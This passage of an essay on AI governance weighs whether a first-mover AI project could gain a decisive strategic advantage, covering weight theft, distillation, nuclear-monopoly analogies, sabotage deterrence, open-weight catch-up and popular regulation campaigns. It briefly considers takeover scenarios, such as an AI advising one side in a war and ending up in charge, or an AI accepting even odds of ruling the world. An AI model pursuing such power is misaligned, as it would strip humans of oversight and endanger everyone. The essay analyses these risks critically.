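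The companies' security record gives some reason for concern. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and read employees' discussions of its technology. The company told its staff but not the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. While working at Google, he copied confidential files about its AI chips and supercomputers and was secretly setting up his own company in China. Neither the hacker nor Ding took a frontier model's parameters, but a determined intelligence service could probably get further than they did.

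Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in, by training their own model on its answers to a huge number of questions. This method is called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A model trained this way is usually less capable than the original, but it can help a follower catch up. A commercial project sells access to its model to pay for the next one, and that access makes distillation possible.

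Theft could end a project's lead overnight. A developer that is six months ahead might plan to spend that time on safety, but a rival army could steal its model and use it without the same caution. Governments know the most about foreign spies and can vet staff and warn companies of attacks, so a project has good reason to work closely with its own government. But officials who guard the model's parameters and decide which employees may see them would also be well placed to take control of the project.

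## Whether being first would stop the others

Yudkowsky insisted that AI needed a particular design, but he was openly contemptuous of government regulation that might enforce one. On 10 May 2006, in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Hibbard (2006) asked whether the Singularity Institute meant to build AI before any other organisation and "take over the world before governments have time to react". If not, Hibbard wanted to know how anyone except a government would make other builders use the design.

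The sixth premise of the build-first plan is that being first lets a project stop the others. Supporters often leave this unstated, but the plan needs some version of it, because a project that builds a safe AI and then does nothing with its lead leaves every army free to build a dangerous one a few months later. Yudkowsky's "Sysop" of 2001, which would have run the solar system, was close to the answer Hibbard suspected. Later writers usually use the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage", which means a superiority large enough to let its holder dominate the world.

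### From a small lead to a decisive one

In this argument, an intelligence explosion could put a project with a slightly better AI many generations of technology ahead within months. The project could then use the AI to invent weapons and defences until it was able to disable every rival's nuclear forces before anyone fired back. After that, it could forbid anyone else to build advanced AI and enforce the ban.

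In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong compared a lead in AI development with the early spread of nuclear weapons. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, on average almost five years apart. Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it, so the Soviet Union and Britain might have taken longer without it.

Shulman and Armstrong did not expect any single weapon to be decisive. Drones, for example, barely change the balance between leading armies, because a state that is slightly behind can still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. But a state that was many generations ahead might be able to disarm a nuclear rival safely. If AI sped up progress enough, they argued, a lead as short as the gaps between different countries' first nuclear tests would let the leader secure a monopoly. Securing it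 would require far less money and cause far fewer deaths than preserving the American nuclear monopoly would have after 1945.

Aschenbrenner argues along the same lines in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of Situational Awareness, and adds that every month of lead will matter for safety. But IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that America would not become supreme just by reaching superintelligence a week before China. The size of the capability gap matters, and if Chinese AI always stays nearly as good as American AI, China is unlikely to lose its power.

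### The monopoly that the United States did not use

For four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, but it did not use them to stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Some people wanted it to. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* describes one option at the time as building up the American arsenal, threatening a nuclear attack and carrying it out if necessary. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to attack in 1947.

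According to a reader's summary of his chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), Bostrom's explanation is that the moral, economic, political and human costs of a war to conquer the world were too high. An attack might also have failed, because the United States had only about a dozen bombs in mid-1947 and about fifty a year later, and its bombers would have had to get past Soviet air defences.

Readers of Bostrom's book argued about this in the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014). One thought the United States could have dominated the world if it had been ruthless enough. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities would probably not have crippled it. This reader added that Stalin might have responded by overrunning the rest of Europe. A third suggested that a government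 would refuse even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed, but an AI that did not mind risk might accept them.

American leaders also thought they had more time than they did. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recounts that some senior officials did not want to believe the American nuclear monopoly was over, even after weather aircraft had collected radioactive particles from the Soviet test of August 1949. A country or project that overestimates its lead may put off using it until the lead is gone.

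The American nuclear monopoly is evidence that a country can have a far superior weapon and still be unable, or unwilling, to disarm its main rival. Supporters of the sixth premise can reply that the bomb was a crude tool. Astral Codex Ten suggests that a superintelligence might change a regime without bloodshed, which decent people would be more willing to attempt than a nuclear war. That would remove the moral obstacle only if the superintelligence could do it reliably, and its owners might be unable to find out without trying.

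### What a six-month lead buys

Suppose that AI makes research *k* times as fast as it is now, first for the leader and six months later for its rival. By the time the rival speeds up, the leader is ahead by

0.5 × *k*

years of progress at today's pace. If AI makes no difference to the pace, the leader is half a year ahead. If research goes eight times as fast, it is four years ahead, which is as long as the American nuclear monopoly lasted. At a hundred times the pace, it is fifty years ahead. (The speeds are only illustrations.)

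If progress is gradual, a six-month lead gives the project a useful but modest advantage. The project can test its model for longer, repair software before its rivals can attack it, and earn money, but it cannot disarm anybody. Even a fifty-year lead might not be enough for that, since the Soviet army of 1976 would lose a conventional war against a modern army but could still destroy most of its enemy's cities with nuclear weapons. A decisive advantage therefore depends on defeating nuclear weapons, whether by finding every hidden missile and submarine, shooting down the missiles, or breaking into the systems that launch them.

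AI might help with all of these, but it would help the other side too. The Modern War Institute expects the contest between hiding weapons and finding them to speed up but not end. For example, AI could detect a submarine from tiny disturbances in the sea, but it could also control decoys that imitate one. Leads in this contest may be short and hard to measure. Manufacturing would also slow the leader down. An AI could perhaps design a missile shield in a week, but the leader would still have to build it, and rivals would probably see the work. A sudden advantage would be most likely in cyberattack, which needs no new factories.

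Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2014 discussion that only a fast and surprising change would make AI exceptional. If AI research suddenly became the most valuable activity in the world, a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources might end up with 90 per cent of them. If the change came slowly, other people would have time to invest in AI research too. He added that a project with a billion-dollar budget would still be smaller than the world's militaries even if it became a thousand times as productive. That comparison is less reassuring now, because OpenAI expected to spend $50 billion on compute alone in 2026.

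KatjaGrace similarly suggested that until an AI does most of the work of improving itself, most of its improvement comes from the rest of the world, so everyone else is probably improving at a similar rate. A project would then enter the intelligence explosion with rivals close behind, and the outcome would depend on the next few months.

A project might not need to outproduce the world if it could find allies. Commenters cited Cortés and Pizarro, who each conquered an empire with a few hundred Spaniards. Others objected that the Spaniards owed much of their success to European diseases and large numbers of local rebels. One commenter answered that an AI could get similar help by advising one side in a war between people and ending up in charge. This is a plausible way for a machine or a ruthless group to take power, but a terrible one for a safety-focused project, which would have to exploit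 a world war to prevent a catastrophe.

### How quickly rivals copy

A lead ends when a rival steals, copies or independently approximates the leader's system. If a rival would need *T* years to catch up by its own research and *L* years to copy the system, the leader's advantage is at most

*k* × (the smaller of *T* and *L*).

An intelligence explosion makes *k* large, but a large *k* does not help if *L* is close to zero, as it would be if a spy stole the model's parameters. Imitating the model takes longer than stealing it, and researchers have begun to measure how long.

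The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones on tests of hacking ability. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as the best closed models of February 2026 on 70 short tasks, and about as well as a model from November 2025 on longer simulated attacks.

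AISI regards the longer attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them, and says its methods may slightly underestimate the open-weight models. Other estimates are similar. Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind the best closed models. For AI in general, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind closed ones.

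At the current pace of progress, a leader can expect to be the only developer with a new capability for perhaps half a year, and often for less, since another closed developer may match it sooner. Followers also need not copy the leader's precautions. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind on capability but much further behind on safety. A careful project that reaches a capability first may therefore show less careful projects that the capability is achievable, but not make them any more careful.

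A fast enough intelligence explosion could change this. A six-month lead would be large if the leader's AI made decades of progress in that time, and a stolen copy of last month's model would be of little use against this month's. But the leader would have to prevent theft throughout the explosion, when its model would be the most valuable thing in the world to steal.

### Why a rival might strike first

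A state that expected to lose the race could try to sabotage the leader. In 2025 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argued that states could deter each other from seeking a monopoly on superintelligence by threatening sabotage. They reasoned that a state that hurried might lose control of its AI, which would endanger every state, or keep control and be able to threaten the survival of the others. Its rivals would have reason to interfere in either case, by secretly disrupting its training runs or, if that failed, by physically damaging its data centres.

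They compared the result to mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which neither side could attack without being destroyed in return. In their version, no state would openly bid for dominance, because it would expect the others to wreck the project before it finished. This is a serious problem for the sixth premise, because the more convincingly a project claims that it will soon be able to stop everyone else, the more reason its rivals have to stop it first.

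Even a modest lead might provoke rivals to attack. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which China expects America to reach superintelligence three months before it does. The Chinese government might then have to choose between giving up and doing "something dramatic", such as attacking American data centres. In a war game about an AI race, players who came second regularly started a direct military conflict.

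But the threat of sabotage may be hard to use well. Modern War Institute doubts that either side would know when the other had crossed the crucial threshold. A model that has begun to improve itself leaves no trace like the radioactive particles that the Soviet bomb left in the air. A state might therefore wait too long out of caution, or attack a project that was nowhere near superintelligence out of fear. Attacking a nuclear power's data centres could also start the war that everyone wanted to avoid.

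If deterrence works, a military that tried to build superintelligence alone would have to fear for its data centres, just as a safety-focused project would. The threat could then delay dangerous AI whoever was in the lead, and a safety-focused project would not have to win a race to get that benefit.

### A race that defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses the assumptions behind the race to superintelligence to argue against racing. It assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. The paper argues that a state has no strong reason to race unless these assumptions hold, and that racing is extremely dangerous if they do.

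A rival that believed the assumptions would see the project as a threat to its existence, which could lead to war. Katzke and Futerman quote Amodei's 2024 proposal that democracies use AI "to achieve robust military superiority", which they think gives China and Russia a clear reason to worry. The builder could also lose control of the machine, which by assumption can defeat any army, including the builder's own. Rivals could match or interrupt a gradual advance, so the advantage has to arrive suddenly, and that leaves the least time to learn how to control the machine. Even if everything worked, the few people in charge of the machine could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as they could a foreign state.

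Spies make the builder's position worse. If they can steal its research, its rivals will keep pace and the lead will disappear. If they cannot, its rivals have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for a state to race without a serious risk of war, and none of them is much help:

- Its rivals may not have noticed how important superintelligence is. But then they are not racing, and there is no need to beat them.
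- It may hide how far it has got, which is unlikely for a project that needs so many chips, power stations and researchers.
- Its rivals may think they can still win. But then the race is very close, and the builder has no time to spare for safety.

A comfortable lead therefore invites attack, and a narrow one leaves no room for caution. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does but would rather race if the other races. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let *q* be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is then worth 10*q*, and racing is worth

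2*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + *q*.

A state should hold back if *q* is above one in nine, or about 11 per cent, so a little trust is enough. But this result depends heavily on winning alone having a low value. If a state valued winning alone at 9 instead of 2, it would need to be more than 50 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Leaders who expect to control the machine easily will value winning more, so they will need much more trust before they hold back.

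Fear of a rival can also lead a state to accept a known danger. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States builds a superintelligence despite a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, because it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will otherwise build one and considers that outcome as bad as losing control.

The argument is strongest against a state that wants to dominate its rivals. It is weaker against a company that only wants a few extra months for testing, although a foreign government may not believe the company's aim is so limited. The argument also assumes that states are well informed. A rival might not notice the danger until too late, and the project could then gain a decisive advantage without a war. But a rival that unaware was not about to build superintelligence itself, so the project had less reason to rush.

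### The power to disarm every army

If the project succeeds and nobody attacks it, whoever runs it will have the power that the plan was supposed to keep out of anyone's hands. Shulman and Armstrong warned that a country with a monopoly on the intelligence explosion might use it to establish permanent totalitarian rule. A project's good intentions are some protection, but its members would also have to trust each other. Bostrom observed that people in a position to seize power must worry about "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders".

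A defender can answer that the AI need not rule much. One commenter in the 2014 discussion imagined an AI that let human development continue normally and intervened only to block existential catastrophes. If somebody secretly started to build a dangerous AI, the first AI would disable the computers without harming anyone. This is much more attractive than an ordinary dictatorship, and closer to a police force than an army. However, everyone else would have to trust the project's claim that the AI had exactly these values and would keep them, and a general whose laboratory it disabled would probably call that an act of war.

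The project's own government could also stand in the way. KatjaGrace pointed out that even if the United States could have used its nuclear monopoly to dominate the world, a small group within the country could hardly have done so. The physicists who built the bomb did not decide where to drop it. A private project that wanted to disarm foreign armies would need either its government's cooperation or enough power to defy it. If the government cooperated, it would want to choose whom to disarm, and the project would probably lose control of its AI. If the project acted alone, it would in effect be attacking every other government while carrying out a coup against its own. The fifth and sixth premises are therefore very hard to satisfy together.

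### Using a lead for less than domination

Instead of trying to disarm its rivals, a project could use its lead for defence, which is the most modest option. If its AI is the first that can find a certain kind of software flaw, the project can help people repair such flaws before anyone else can exploit them. A rival could still build an AI with the same ability, but that AI would have fewer flaws to exploit. This works only where defenders can make most of the repairs before the project loses its lead.

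Leading by example requires even less of rivals. Amodei's "race to the top" relies on other companies copying good practices, and there is some sign that even distant competitors take precautions. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working attacks on software before publishing the parameters (Maier 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). This suggests that a rival can have an interest in safety without anyone forcing it, though Moonshot may have acted for its own reasons rather than because of Anthropic's example.

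A lead might also help a project bargain for a treaty. A leading developer can offer to slow down, share the benefits or admit inspectors, and its rivals have more to gain from such an offer than from one by a developer that is behind. Shulman and Armstrong thought that states had even stronger reasons to agree on AI than on nuclear weapons, since an intelligence explosion would endanger all of them. They also thought that if early AI systems gave some powers a decisive advantage without causing a catastrophe, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules and allow the world to "go slow" afterwards.

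An offer from a country with a monopoly can easily look like a way to keep the monopoly. The United States made such an offer in 1946, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Under the Baruch Plan, an international body would have taken control of dangerous nuclear technology everywhere, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union refused. It expected its opponents to outvote it in the United Nations, and it would have had to accept the controls while the Americans still had the bomb.

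Rivals of roughly equal strength might find it easier to agree, because neither would have to trust the other with a permanent advantage. If so, a careful project would need to be near the front to have influence, but not far ahead. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Such a delay would depend on enforceable rules for all the leading builders, and no single company could impose it by being first.

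### Seven months of Claude Mythos

Anthropic gave the sixth premise a small test in April 2026, when it restricted access to Claude Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. It still restricts access to its Mythos models so that it can monitor their use and block dangerous requests. The company had something like the lead that the build-first plan is meant to secure, but only in one field.

Another American company, OpenAI, was close behind. AISI found that Mythos Preview (the April version) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever measured, in the same month. Chinese developers took longer. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's Kimi K3 an overall score of 32.2 per cent, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

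Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published its parameters in November. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the model matched Mythos 5, Anthropic's June version, on three new simulated networks, even though Moonshot had announced a reduction in its hacking ability. Anyone could therefore download a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5 and about seven months after Mythos Preview in April. Martin (2026) explains in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that once the parameters were public, Moonshot could no longer restrict how people used the model, and users could remove its safety features.

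Neither Mythos 5 nor Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, but two other models had done so by 1 December, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. The leading companies therefore stayed ahead of open-weight models but could not keep any particular ability to themselves for long.

The delay was still useful to defenders. In a speech on 3 November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever. Large technology companies were repairing hundreds in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that runs much of the internet, had repaired more than a thousand in a month. But the agency's head also warned of a "real prospect" of far more attacks in the months ahead, according to Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming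 months, warns cyber chief*. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that the specialists who respond to attacks were already under strain after a flood of serious flaws came to light in October, which he took as a sign that the system was working.

On 24 November the Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. It said attackers were combining widely available hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently than before.

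The rise began before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters, so attackers had not needed an open-weight model as good as Mythos 5. Older open-weight models and resold access were enough to attack organisations with poor security. Anthropic could not stop attackers from using other developers' models, even though it could keep its own best model away from most of them.

Mythos did not set off an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic did not try to disarm anyone with it, so this test cannot rule out that a much faster rise in capability could give the first developer a decisive advantage. It is better evidence about the gradual progress that developers have seen. In those conditions, being first gave a careful company several months to help defenders prepare, but did not enable it to stop the next developer.

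## What a mass popular campaign could do

A law can bind every company in a country at once, which no project can do just by being first. Hibbard wanted to win such laws through public pressure. He argued that wealthy and powerful institutions would build advanced AI and give it their own values, and that even well-meaning ones might "fatally compromise safety for mildly selfish motives". People had restrained such institutions before through the consumer, environmental and social justice movements. He concluded that a similar movement would have to make elected governments regulate AI, and then keep pressing officials to enforce the rules.

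Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, compared regulating AI with banning it and with leaving it unregulated. He thought a ban would fail because people would want the benefits of AI and outlaws would build it anyway. He put the chance of unsafe AI without regulation close to 1, though he gave no calculation. He considered regulation the best of a bad set of choices.

Public campaigns have helped create federal regulators before. In 1965 Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* accused American carmakers of selling dangerous cars, and the next year Congress passed a law that led to federal safety standards and an agency to enforce them. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and the Environmental Protection Agency opened that December. Both agencies outlasted the public excitement. But car crashes and smog were already hurting people,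 while the worst harms from AI have not happened yet.

Hibbard expected this difficulty. He thought regulation would have little political support until machines showed real intelligence, which he expected to take decades. He also thought science fiction had already prepared people to be frightened when that happened. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) quotes a Minnesota truck driver who explained the public's worry about AI by recalling the film *Terminator*. Hibbard predicted that politicians would be no more willing to allow unregulated AI than unregulated nuclear power, but so far they have been much more willing.

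### One enforceable rule

In May 2003 Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to name one rule, specific enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome if a government tried to enforce it. Yudkowsky said that every supporter of AI regulation he had met had failed to name one.

Hibbard offered a draft three days later. Any machine that learned and could perform at least 10¹⁵ operations a second would have to start with human happiness as its only goal, and software trained by experts would judge that happiness. Harmless programs could get exemptions, and courts would settle disputes. Hibbard said he had no experience of politics or law enforcement and expected professionals to improve the draft.

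He described two ways to enforce it. Under the strict one, only a government project modelled on the Manhattan Project could build such machines. It would develop several competing designs, and the national academies of science and engineering would check them all. Under the looser one, private projects could get licences, but they would have inspectors in their design teams and the designers would have to prove that they complied.

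Yudkowsky replied that he did not try to pass regulations, but that if he did, he would prohibit Hibbard's design, which he called "invariably fatal". He was right about the content of the rule, because a law that fixed an AI's goal in 2003 could have made a serious mistake compulsory. Legislators have since mostly regulated what developers do, not what values their AIs have. SB 53, which California passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise safety concerns. Officials can enforce these duties, which probably improve the odds a little, and that is all Yudkowsky's challenge required. The duties would not stop a company that openly followed a dangerous plan.

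Hibbard's number has aged badly, but his method has not. In 2003 his limit was 25 times the speed of the supercomputer he gave as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. A single H100 chip now reaches it. California's law instead counts the total operations used to train a model and sets its threshold at 10²⁶. One H100 at full speed would take

10²⁶ / 10¹⁵ = 10¹¹ seconds,

or about 3,200 years, to perform that many, while 100,000 of them would take 12 days. The threshold therefore covers only developers with very large computers, as Hibbard intended.

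He also had sensible ideas about finding illegal projects. Although chips were everywhere, few factories made them, so governments could require those factories to make chips that stopped working in large clusters without an inspection certificate. Police could also recruit informers, since an ambitious project needs many people, some of whom would take bribes or fall out with each other. Chipmaking is now even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Researchers have proposed locks much like Hibbard's. Some employees of leading AI companies have become informers without bribes, publicly warning about their employers' work.

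Hibbard suggested treaties banning military use of learning machines above the limit, with inspections by a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. No such treaty exists, and armies now use far more powerful machines every day.

The Institute later changed its mind about rules. In November 2025, by then called MIRI, it published a draft treaty that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Its researchers had come to accept Hibbard's approach of controlling AI through chips and inspections, and they went further by proposing a prohibition, which he had thought impossible.

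### Whether the public can judge

In a 2012 dialogue with Hibbard, Muehlhauser doubted that educating the public would help much. He thought history suggested that most people could not make wise decisions with such complex information, though experts might do no better. Hibbard agreed that this lack of wisdom was frustrating, but replied that the environmental, consumer safety, civil rights and arms control movements had still had some successes.

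Voters can decide how much risk they will accept, and from whom, without understanding a model's design. Americans' views on the pace of AI have been fairly consistent. In February 2026, 63 per cent of adults told the Pew Research Center that AI was advancing too quickly, and only 2 per cent said too slowly. In the October poll that Fortune reported, by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64 per cent chose "too fast". Between the two polls, models escaped and the companies themselves issued warnings, so most people had evidently formed their view before then.

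Americans' answers about what to do depend on the choices they are given. Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults and found that just under two-thirds favoured an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered adults four options for American companies, and 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. A campaign for slower, regulated development therefore starts with more support than one for a ban.

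In a December 2025 Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters preferred careful development of AI over rapid development aimed at staying ahead of countries like China. They were much more divided on who should oversee it, with 28 per cent choosing the industry, 26 per cent state governments and 24 per cent Congress. Muehlhauser's doubt is therefore more reasonable about the details of a law than about its purpose. Public pressure can make legislators act, but it gives them little guidance on where to set a threshold or what an inspector should look for.

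The polls also bear on the old disagreement between Hibbard and Yudkowsky. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 per cent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent chose AI agents doing so on their own. Most of the public shares Hibbard's main fear, which makes it the easier one to organise a movement around, though not necessarily the greater danger.

### The campaign at the end of 2026

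In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. The first signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year.

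PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, organises volunteers and protests for an international pause. ControlAI, based in London, lobbies politicians one by one, and by December 2025 more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Both groups endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Endorsements from unions and churches are a better sign of a broad movement than celebrity signatures, because these organisations have members they can mobilise.

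Very few people have protested so far. *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covers a march in July. In September, about two dozen people rallied outside a technology conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*). On 19 November, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems improve AI systems. Police arrested at least four for blocking the doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day*). The Ban RSI campaign has called its next rally for 7 December at California's State Capitol.

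A separate protest in New York that day had different aims. *Multiple Arrests Reported at Anthropic’s IPO* (Wilkins, 2026) describes people who feared that a collapse in AI shares would hurt ordinary workers' pensions and who objected to Anthropic's military work. Hibbard had hoped that a movement would build on existing worries such as privacy and lost jobs. Such a coalition can grow quickly, but its members may settle for different things. A law that protected pensions or jobs would satisfy some of them without making superintelligence safer.

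In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the campaign's most ambitious bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying such systems, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. The approval process resembles the licensing and design reviews that Hibbard proposed in 2003, but the permanent ban goes further than his proposal.

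Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared almost two weeks before the sponsors unveiled the bill, so the voters surveyed can only have judged a description of it. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports another survey, in which more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence at all. Opinions like these change the law only if people vote on them, and many voters who dislike AI care more about prices, jobs or immigration.

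### Restraining companies

Campaigners have had their clearest successes against companies, mostly at the state level. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic dangers and to be able to shut them down. Much of the industry lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed the weaker SB 53, which Anthropic supported. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. In September 2026 Newsom ordered officials to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies.

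In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Some large technology companies had wanted the ban, but governors of both parties, child-safety groups and musicians had opposed it. Broad public pressure defeated a powerful industry, much as Hibbard imagined. However, the vote only protected the states' right to make rules, and most of the people who fought the ban were not worried about superintelligence.

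Employees can pressure a company more directly than voters can. In 2017 Google began helping the Pentagon with Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone footage. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter in April 2018 saying Google should not be in the business of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons.

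The Pentagon lost a supplier, but the project continued. Palantir took over much of the work, and American forces still use Maven. Google gradually returned to military work. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees after protests over a contract with the Israeli government, and in February 2025 it dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons. By the end of that year its Gemini model was on the Pentagon's AI website.

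The protest therefore changed what one company did for about seven years and had little lasting effect on what the army could do. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 had much the same result. Pressure on a single company works only while its competitors hold back too, which is why Hibbard wanted a law. Google's employees might have achieved more if they had demanded rules for every military supplier while they had influence.

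### Restraining a country's own army

Laws on AI companies usually do not apply to militaries. The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive law of its kind, excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, points out that a European company that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on. American states cannot tell the Pentagon what to build. A campaign could therefore win every law it is likely to get in the next few years without restricting the builders that the build-first plan was originally meant to beat.

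The nuclear freeze movement is the best test of whether a mass campaign can do more. In 1980 the American researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. On 12 June 1982 about a million people marched in New York for disarmament, and that autumn voters approved the freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983, but the Senate did not. President Reagan opposed the freeze, sent new missiles to Europe and won 49 states in the 1984 election.

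The freeze never happened, but Reagan softened his language about the Soviet Union in 1984, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles. Historians disagree about how much credit the movement deserves. It made arms control popular and put pressure on Reagan to negotiate, but the treaty also depended on a new Soviet leader who wanted one. Sanders told Cappelletti that Reagan's talks with Gorbachev were a model for an agreement with China on AI. The treaty is an encouraging example of what rivals can agree to, but it took several years and a movement thousands of times larger than the crowd outside Anthropic.

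A small group of experts can sometimes do better. In the early 1990s the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch campaigned, without huge marches, against lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently. In the autumn of 1995 the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could have done this, and countries agreed on a treaty banning such weapons. So if Hibbard thought only a mass movement could restrain an army, he was wrong, though this army was giving up something it hardly needed.

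### Restraining foreign armies

Whether armies accept limits on a weapon depends mostly on how useful it is. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, argue that countries weigh a weapon's military value against its horror, meaning the suffering or instability it causes. Nuclear weapons are more horrible than poison gas, but they are also much more valuable, so the nuclear powers have kept them while most countries have given up gas. To be practical, an agreement also needs a clear rule, a way for armies to obey it and for others to check that they do, and preferably few countries whose consent is essential.

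Public opinion is one of the less important factors in whether a weapons ban succeeds. Scharre and Lamberth's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (CNAS, 2022) cites the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof, who thinks that advocacy and public opinion can influence a ban but are "far from decisive". The study also attributes much of the success of the blinding-laser ban to its narrow scope, since armies may still use lasers that dazzle people temporarily.

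The most successful popular campaign was the one against landmines. Six organisations started it in 1992, and 122 countries signed a ban on antipersonnel mines in December 1997. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,300 in 2013. The United States, Russia and China never joined, although the United States almost stopped using such mines after 1991. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, decided to leave the treaty because they no longer felt safe and wanted mines again.

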